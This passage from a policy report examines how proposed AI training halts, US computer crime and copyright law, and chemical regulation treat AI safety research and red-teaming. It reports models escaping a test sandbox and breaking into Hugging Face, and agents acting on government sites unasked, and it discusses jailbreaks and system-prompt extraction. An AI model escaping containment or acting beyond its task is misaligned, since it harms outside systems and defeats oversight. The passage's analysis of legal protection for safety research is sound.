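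The EU definition depends on the aim of the work, while the American one depends on publication. A confidential study of how models represent false statements could therefore be basic research in the EU but not fundamental research in the United States. A red-team exercise to decide whether a product is ready for release has a practical aim, so it isn't basic research in the EU, but it can be fundamental research in the United States if the team is free to publish. Once the team publishes the results, they are in the public domain under both systems.

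The European exemption applies to technology but not software, so it may not cover a controlled program that a laboratory writes for an experiment. However, the EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A researcher in Paris can usually explain controlled technology to a foreign colleague there without a licence, although the colleague may need one to take the information home. The regulation does restrict some technical assistance connected with weapons or military uses.

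## Proposals to halt or license frontier training

The frontier laws mostly require disclosure, and even the FRONTIER Act's registration rule wouldn't let an official refuse to register a developer. If a law halted frontier training or required permission for it, an unclear definition could stop a safety group's experiment. A Senate bill, a draft treaty and a lawsuit each show how this could happen, and OpenAI has tried imposing a halt on itself.

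### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to committee that day, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The bill would create a Department of Energy program to test "advanced" AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these requirements. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, compared with $1,000 a day in New York for a missing disclosure statement.

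This isn't quite a licence, because the bill doesn't bar training or let the department reject a system that does badly in the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The bill supports that prediction, because it would give the department 360 days to send Congress a plan that includes recommended licensing requirements. The bill doesn't define "participate". If participating includes waiting for the results, a slow test could hold up a release for months.

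A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. There is no revenue test, no research exemption and no definition of "substantially modifies". The institute in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds only 10^21, could argue that so little training isn't substantial. This is harder to maintain if the training removed all the model's refusals. Its better argument is that a model on a private server isn't for use in commerce, though that argument gets weaker once the institute posts the weights.

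If the bill did cover the institute, the department could ask for the data used to train the original model, which the institute has never had. Officials would probably be sensible about this, but the bill makes no exception for information a developer can't get, and the minimum fine for a violation found by a court would be $1 million a day.

The bill also lacks the exception for evaluation that all three state laws have. It defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so lending an unreleased model to an outside tester counts as deployment. An institute would have to join a federal testing program before sending its altered model to a co-author, while a large company already in the program would be little affected. The program would test for "scheming behavior", among other things. A model built to deceive would show this at once, but the bill attaches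 no penalty to a bad result.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a far stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a draft moratorium.

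The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what it now takes to train the leading models. The limit for further training of a finished model would be 10^23. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and the applicant would have to disclose all its training code and data.

| Safety project | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | MIRI draft |
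|---|---|---|
| Recording activations from a downloaded model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Probably not covered | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning that model with 10^21 operations | Covered if the change is substantial and the model is for use in commerce | Allowed without approval |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter test model from scratch (8.4 × 10^22) | Not covered | Needs American and Chinese approval |
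| Training a 405-billion-parameter test model from scratch (3.8 × 10^25) | Not covered | Banned, unless the coalition makes an exception |

The treaty restricts the fine-tuning institute less than the Senate bill does, because its limit for further training covers only the new run and excludes the compute already used to train the model. 10^22 operations is enough to fine-tune a 405-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, which is plenty for most safety experiments.

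The limit on chips would be stricter. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 16 bits per number, the weights of that 405-billion-parameter model and the adjustments calculated for them during training take up about 1,620 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s hold. Fine-tuning the whole model in the usual way would therefore require a monitored facility, even though the run itself would need no approval.

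Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. A new method for training models to be honest wouldn't be on the list, so its developers would have to test it on smaller runs or persuade the coalition's technical body to add it.

### Which research the draft would restrict

Besides training, the draft restricts research into training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or greatly reduce the compute needed, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The coalition would classify each restricted activity as either "prohibited" or "controlled" (monitored by governments). Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

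Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a limit on compute alone would fail because algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain they cite, a training run of 10^22 operations could achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^23 operations four years earlier.

The research restrictions contain no express exemption for safety work. They depend on what the research would do, not on the researcher's motive. A study of how a model represents false statements would be unrestricted, but a training method that made models more honest and also much better at long tasks could be restricted.

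The article covers methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities, while its commentary calls for a ban on all research that "might increase the capabilities of AIs". An interpretability paper showing that half of a network's connections do nothing would probably be allowed under the article's wording but banned under the commentary's, because developers could use the finding to build a cheaper model. Researchers could ask the coalition's research division for a ruling, but the division could later change the categories.

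The technical body could exempt activities "such as safety evaluations" from the training limits, even for runs above 10^24, but the United States or China could veto any exemption. Evaluation doesn't usually involve training, so the clause is probably most useful for testers who fine-tune a model to find out what it can do. Because of the words "such as", interpretability and model organisms research might also qualify, but this isn't guaranteed.

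Inspectors could scrutinise even unrestricted work. They could interview researchers in neighbouring fields, monitor where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, as many alignment teams' projects would be.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a treaty text whose first article is almost the same as MIRI's. The paper argues that supporters of a treaty must show that superintelligence would be catastrophic, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. It finds that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the last two points far less fully than the first.

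### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to impose a halt without new legislation. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. When the report was published on November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

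Press accounts differ on how much the order would cover. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports a request to stop the companies from "developing or deploying new AI models". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes an attempt to block further development of the most advanced models. The difference matters to the companies' safety teams because a small model trained to hide its mistakes would fall under the first description but not the second.

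A ban on recursive self-improvement could also affect safety work, because companies use their models to help with alignment research and use the results to train the next model. A judge who granted an order would have to decide whether this research counts as recursive self-improvement, and whether the companies could keep testing their existing models.

An injunction binds the defendants and people acting with them, so a university or nonprofit working on its own could still experiment, though it would eventually run short of new models to study. An outside tester under contract with a defendant might have to stop.

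The suit may not get that far, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property. That is difficult when the main harm they allege is a future catastrophe. They must also persuade a judge that building general AI is already unlawful or unfair, although California's frontier law regulates it without forbidding it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 and kept evaluation going only during the first pause. The trouble began in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

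OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. A halt with a safety exemption would look roughly like this.

The second pause covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. It ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, the agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked,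 as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

OpenAI's monitoring rules help explain why it stopped both training and evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rules cover both reinforcement learning and evaluations when a capable model is using tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the training run or evaluation immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In both activities the model acts on a computer, and the danger depends on what it can reach from there. Evaluations can be riskier than training because testers often switch safeguards off.

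It makes more sense for a law that halts training to separate work in which a model can act on outside systems from work in which it can't than to exempt or halt all evaluation. Exempting all evaluation would have allowed the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in, while halting all of it would have prevented the smaller tests OpenAI used to decide whether training could safely resume. Recording a model's activations while it answers fixed questions on an isolated machine carries little risk that the model will act on outside systems.

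The September pause was also narrow, covering some of OpenAI's own safety testing but not its product launches. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) reports that the company released a new model four days after announcing the pause.

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If a legislature adopted this and let an official reject the documents, the requirement would become a training licence. Developers would need evaluations to get permission, so the law would have to let them evaluate a model before they had permission to train it further.

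### Whether a halt should exempt safety work

The case for an exemption is that people can't learn to oversee capable AI without experimenting on it. A monitor that catches a small model's lies may miss those of a model that has information about how the monitor works. In November 2026, four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A halt on evaluation would stop that work. MIRI's draft also depends on such research, since one possible condition for lifting its restrictions is that the alignment field has been solving problems for years.

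Supporters of a strict halt can reply that researchers already have plenty to study. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and nobody fully understands any of them. The MIRI draft would leave these models available.

That reply works for the first several years of a halt but gets weaker after that. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where humanity might not recover from a failure. If they are right, research on today's models won't be enough to solve those problems, and research on stronger models could cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. Their draft suggests a single internationally monitored project that would develop AI cautiously once conditions allowed. Until then, they would accept that the halt slows safety research.

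Opponents of an exemption also point out that safety training often makes models more capable. Teaching a model to notice and admit its errors, for example, may make it a better programmer. Researchers can measure how often safety training has this effect. One reply is that much safety work involves no training. An evaluation or an interpretability study may still show a developer how to build a stronger model, but the developer would have to train that model to benefit, and the halt would forbid it. This reply doesn't support exempting a large training run whose purpose is safety.

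The other worry is that a company or government could keep developing models and call it safety research, since safety research and commercial development look so alike. Inspectors can often tell training from ordinary use, because training requires chips to exchange far more data, but they can't tell from this traffic why someone is training a model. The United States or China could therefore mistake the other's genuine safety project for cheating.

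Supporters of an exemption can answer that exempt projects could accept closer inspection than other projects. That would work for small projects, which couldn't hide much. For a training run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to judge the developer's intentions, and if the developer misled them, it would end up with a frontier model.

Both objections apply weakly to research on existing models but strongly to large new training runs. A halt could safely exempt most interpretability work and many contained evaluations. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because a short run can produce either a useful test model or a more dangerous one. MIRI's allowance of 10^22 operations is a reasonable solution, because inspectors can check how much compute a team used more easily than why they used it.

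## What computer crime and copyright law did about good-faith research

Security researchers faced broad prohibitions decades before AI safety researchers did. They find weaknesses by breaking into systems, and the laws against breaking in applied largely regardless of motive. Courts, prosecutors and regulators have since narrowed several of these laws, some of which also apply to people who test AI models.

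### Unauthorized access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information that way. It applies to practically every computer connected to the internet. Private parties can also sue under it, but they usually need to have lost at least $5,000.

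The CFAA doesn't define "authorization". For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that users who broke a website's terms of service no longer had it. That reading would make many red-teamers criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the tests that researchers publish, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

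The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The phrase covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, a test the majority compared to asking whether a gate is up or down. Van Buren had only misused information he was entitled to see.

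A tester with an ordinary paid account already has access to the model. Asking it to write malware may break the terms of service, but doesn't give the tester access to a part of the system that was closed to them. The Court left open, though, whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether a contract can too. A federal judge had given researchers a more direct answer the year before, in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and the judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA.

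Testers are in a weaker legal position once the developer has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a new account after receiving such a letter could face the same claim.

### The policy against prosecution

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, this had long been the department's informal position. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely for good-faith "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability", design the work to avoid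 harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, such research.

This definition suits some kinds of AI testing better than others. Tricking a chatbot into revealing another customer's messages exposes a security flaw. It is less clear that a model has a security flaw if it gives biased hiring advice or lies about its own work, though evaluations commonly test for both.

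The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it, and defendants can't enforce it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has "no effect on civil CFAA liability", so a company can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors would decline to charge.

States have their own computer crime laws, which the policy doesn't affect. In 2021, Missouri's governor threatened to have a newspaper reporter prosecuted for revealing that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its page source. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges after an investigation that lasted months.

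### Digital locks and copyright

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumvention, which means getting past a digital lock that controls access to copyrighted material. Congress was mainly worried about piracy, but most software is copyrighted, so the ban also covered people who bypassed a product's protections to look for flaws.

An early dispute involved Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University. A music industry group had invited the public to try to break its digital watermarks, and Felten's team succeeded. In 2001 the industry warned the team that presenting its paper could violate the law. The researchers withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another four months later, after the industry denied that it intended to sue.

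Congress had included exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but both are narrow. Encryption researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a court considers whether they work in the field or have training in it. Security testers need authorization from the computer's owner or operator, which independent researchers often can't get.

Congress also let the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Librarian granted narrow exemptions for security research in 2006 (for copy protection on music CDs) and 2010 (for video games), then a broader one in 2015. The broader exemption was last renewed in 2024 and is still available. It applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work.

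These exemptions have to be renewed regularly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in 2023 nobody filed a petition for the latest round to renew an exemption that helped disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, so it was not on the list recommended for renewal. The exemptions also cover only the act of circumvention. They don't allow a researcher to distribute a circumvention tool, even to colleagues who want to repeat the test.

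### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters later broadened the request to cover research into AI "trustworthiness". In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it, mainly because section 1201 probably didn't prohibit the research.

The U.S. Copyright Office examined three obstacles that supporters had described:

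- **Accounts.** Researchers whom a company has banned sometimes open new accounts. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid login details isn't circumvention, even without permission. Hacking the login system could be.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many queries a user can send in a given time. They require users to hold back, whereas an access control in the legal sense requires them to supply something, such as a password. Waiting between queries is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's own documentation teaches users how to do it.
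- **Safeguards.** A model processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt. Nor does safety training seem to be an effective lock, since a practically unlimited variety of prompts get past it and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

The office also doubted that an exemption would help, because the researchers wanted to test models on company servers and a company could still close their accounts. Supporters cited a jailbreaking study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The office took this as evidence that suspensions hampered research, but not that section 1201 did. It found no concrete example of a project abandoned because of the law.

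The Hacking Policy Council (2024) had argued that the many signatories of an open letter on the subject showed that a chilling effect was highly likely. Such an effect is hard to prove with examples, because people who drop an idea rarely leave a record of it. But the office had already concluded that the law probably didn't apply, so it reasonably wanted more than general fears. It also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal.

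The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the office must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of the legal analysis but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt could be circumvention. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that developers often give a model and train it not to reveal. In NTIA's view, a researcher who extracts them this way gets past an access control.

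The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news" for researchers. The reasoning is useful in a dispute, but courts don't have to follow it, and the office limited several of its conclusions to the evidence it had. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

The table combines the office's analysis with the CFAA cases. It doesn't cover breach-of-contract claims, which a company could bring over most of the tests on its own servers.

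| What the tester does | Section 1201 | CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer | Should not apply | Should not apply |
| Jailbreaks a chatbot from a valid account | Probably doesn't apply; NTIA would treat extracting a system prompt differently | Probably doesn't apply after *Van Buren* |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably doesn't apply | Could apply, especially after a written demand to stop |
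| Breaks into the login system | Could well apply | Applies |

Interpretability researchers who work on downloaded weights therefore face little risk from either law. People who test closed models face more risk, mostly from the company that runs the model.

### Encryption code and intrusion software

Export law restricted security researchers as well. Besides the exclusion for fundamental research, two disputes over computer code changed what they could share.

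Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before those judges reached a decision.

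The case therefore left no binding appellate precedent, but a US law requiring a licence to publish red-teaming code would face the same argument. Model weights would be harder to defend as speech, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks.

The second dispute began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software". Its members were mainly concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But the text also covered the technology for developing any software that evades a computer's defences and takes its data or changes how it runs. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's product, explaining to the company how to exploit it could have required a licence.

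The US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government dropped the proposal and sought to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the group excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The US version took effect in 2022, with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

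The 2017 exclusion depends on what people do with the information. If a model under test writes a working attack on a web browser, the tester can send the attack to the browser's maker to get the flaw fixed. Sending it to a foreign laboratory as a test question for that laboratory's models fits the exclusion much less well, even though both are safety work.

### The proposal for an AI safe harbour

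Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that prohibit the work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

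In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy and avoid disrupting services. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. A company could separate researchers from malicious users by letting universities or nonprofits vet applicants in advance, or by reviewing suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process.

The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it does name Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly closed Southen's accounts without refunding the fees. Southen lost money and time but was able to finish the project by opening new accounts.

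The evidence that researchers avoid work altogether is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who described choosing milder attacks to study and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred from safety research entirely, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because people campaigning for a safe harbour may be more likely to remember obstacles. A survey of researchers who had considered testing a closed model, including those who never started, would be much more informative.

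### What companies and legislators have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope was unclear. Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbours at the time, but only for conventional security research, and they reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. IBM's similar policy (2025) covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not protect someone who tests a model for deception.

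HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else pursues them over authorised work. The announcement doesn't name any AI developer that had adopted the standard, and it doesn't mention protection from account suspensions.

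The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the standard and a researcher tests its chatbot with jailbreaks, but the chatbot runs on another company's model. The bank can agree not to sue, but it can't stop the model's developer from objecting.

Legislators have done less. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that protect employees who report dangers but contain no safe harbour for outside testers. Europe's voluntary code of practice goes further than any of these laws by including a promise not to retaliate against evaluators.

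### Britain's defence for authorised testers

A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law. This matters most for tests involving child sexual abuse images, because making or possessing one can be a crime even if the person is trying to prevent abuse. A developer that tests whether its image model can produce such images may commit an offence if the model does. In Britain, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tried to test for this material. As a result, they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

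Parliament responded in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Under section 111, the Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The list also includes offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The defence can cover activities connected with testing whether a technology could create the illegal material, not only typing prompts. The government plans to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

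Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives the minister the power to make regulations. A person has a defence only once regulations are in force and the minister has authorised that person to test. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions a crime.

Advance authorisation makes sense for this material because a small number of trusted testers can do the necessary work, and a looser rule would give offenders an excuse. But advance authorisation would be a poor model for ordinary red-teaming, where many of the useful discoveries come from outsiders whom no minister would have thought to authorise.

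### When a test reaches someone else's computer

In several cyber tests in 2026, AI models entered real systems outside the test. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing was one case, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed others. The testers were doing safety research, but that would probably give them little legal protection.

The Justice Department's policy covers people who access a computer to study its security. These testers were studying a model's hacking ability, not the security of the outside company's computer, which was involved only by accident. The work must also be designed to avoid harm, which is hard to show if the tester switched off the model's safeguards without checking that the model was cut off from the internet. A safe harbour from the model's developer wouldn't help either, because the developer can't authorize access to another company's machines.

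Lack of intent is a better defence. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and an engineer who believed that every target was simulated didn't intend to enter a real company's network. A court might still ask whether the model's actions count as the engineer's own, which is unsettled. The defence gets much weaker if staff see the model attacking a real system and let it continue, or if they knowingly give it a live internet connection and tell it to find targets.

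The outside company might also sue under state law for negligence, which doesn't require intent, arguing that a careful tester would have checked the network first. Allowing that claim seems fair, since a research purpose doesn't justify making a stranger pay for the damage. A safe harbour for AI testing should therefore protect researchers from claims by the owner of the system they set out to test, but not from claims by outsiders.

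### Lessons for drafting

A statute should define good faith by what the researcher does. If a company can decide who acted in good faith, it can withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it. Asking about a researcher's training or employer, as the encryption exception does, favours people with established positions. A fairer test is whether the researcher avoided other people's data, stopped when something went wrong and reported the flaw to someone who could fix it. A court can check most of this from logs and emails. The definition should also cover research into harmful behaviour by AI systems as well as security flaws, or it will leave out much of AI evaluation.

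The statute should also bar civil claims over protected research, including claims for breach of terms that prohibit it, and override state law to the same extent. Someone who tests a closed model is more likely to be sued by the developer than prosecuted, and even a weak claim can be too expensive for a small group to fight.

A law could protect researchers from lawsuits without giving them unlimited use of a company's servers. The Copyright Office's concern about the cost of heavy, unauthorized use of AI models is reasonable. Companies could keep ordinary prices and rate limits but lose the power to ban someone for publishing an unwelcome result.

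Finally, researchers shouldn't have to rely on prosecutors' discretion. A policy can change with the administration, and prosecutors have five years to bring most federal charges, so someone who tests a model under a lenient policy could face charges under a stricter one. A statutory defence would still protect that person, because a later legislature can't remove it for past conduct.

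## How chemical, drug and pathogen laws allow research

Security researchers' defences depend mostly on whether they acted in good faith, which prosecutors and courts judge afterwards. Laws on dangerous materials set more of their conditions in advance, such as how much of a substance a laboratory may make, who must supervise the work and how long officials have to object. None of these laws exempts research completely. Laboratories have worked under most of these conditions for decades, so there is some evidence about which ones slow research.

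### Chemical weapons: purpose and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include "research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes" and those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, according to the treaty text published by India's national authority for the convention, NACWC.

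Schedule 1 of the treaty lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and ricin. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* gives "little or no permitted use" as one criterion for listing a chemical there. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and acquire no more than 1 tonne a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets limits for each type of facility within that total.

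| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national total of 1 tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres | National approval, declarations and international inspection |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Same |
| Further facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Same |
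| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No declaration or inspection under the treaty |

The treaty regulates research on protection against chemical weapons more strictly than medical research. A laboratory studying tumours can make 20 grams of HN2, a Schedule 1 blister agent that doctors have also used against cancer, without declaring it. But making one gram of sarin to test gas-mask filters requires an approved facility that is open to international inspectors. The likely reason is that a country could hide a weapons programme inside a defensive one, since both need the same agents and skills.

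AI red-teaming resembles the gas-mask work, so a government could use the same argument to supervise it more closely than other research. The argument is reasonable for an intelligence agency that tests models for hacking ability, but much weaker for an independent evaluator with no offensive programme to hide.

Checking whether a project's scale fits its stated purpose would work well for AI regulation. If a team says it is studying deception in small models but reserves enough chips for 10^26 operations, an official has good reason to ask why.

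The treaty's accounting would work less well for AI models. A declared facility reports how much of each chemical it produced, consumed and stored, and inspectors can check whether the figures agree. If it started the year with none, made 400 grams and used 350, it should have 50 left. Running a model doesn't use it up, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a count wouldn't reveal the theft. Limiting a laboratory to a small quantity would also give less reassurance than it does with nerve agent, because anyone with one copy of a dangerous model can make more.

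Training compute is only roughly comparable to chemical quantity, and is more like the size of a reaction vessel. The MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters is much like the 100-litre limit on reaction vessels, since both restrict equipment that an inspector can see and count.

### Ordinary chemicals: small amounts and named recipients

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new industrial chemical. The act exempts substances made "only in small quantities solely for" research, including research to develop a product, from this requirement. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* says that nobody has to apply for this exemption.

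The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) adds two main conditions. The maker must tell its staff, and anyone it supplies directly, about health risks it has identified. Only a "technically qualified individual", or someone they directly supervise, may use the substance. The qualified individual needs suitable education, training or experience, but not a professional certificate.

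The regulations define "small" as no more than the research reasonably needs, so a pilot plant can use far more than a university chemist. They also relax the duty to review risk information when the substance stays within laboratories that follow prudent practices.

This approach would work well for sharing altered AI weights. Two institutes with secure servers could exchange a deceptive test model under light conditions, while posting it publicly would remain subject to the ordinary rules. But AI researchers have no accepted practices comparable to those chemists have developed over generations for handling substances of unknown toxicity. Several large companies failed to contain their models during tests in 2026. A limit based on what the research needs would also do little to restrict fine-tuning, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute.

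The EU's REACH regulation lets a company doing product-oriented research avoid registering a substance for five years if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency. The company can usually start two weeks after notifying. The agency can extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for medicines and for substances that the company doesn't put on the market.

The agency can require that only the company's staff and listed customers handle the substance, that the public never receives it, and that the company collects any remaining material for disposal when the exemption ends. A time limit and a list of recipients would suit corporate safety teams, whose research often fails a "sole purpose" test. Collecting leftover material would not work for model weights, since a customer could return a hard drive and keep a copy. Under an exemption for weights, the company could instead let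 outsiders work on its servers and close their accounts when it ends. Researchers could also do interpretability work this way if the servers gave them access to activations.

### New drugs: a 30-day review

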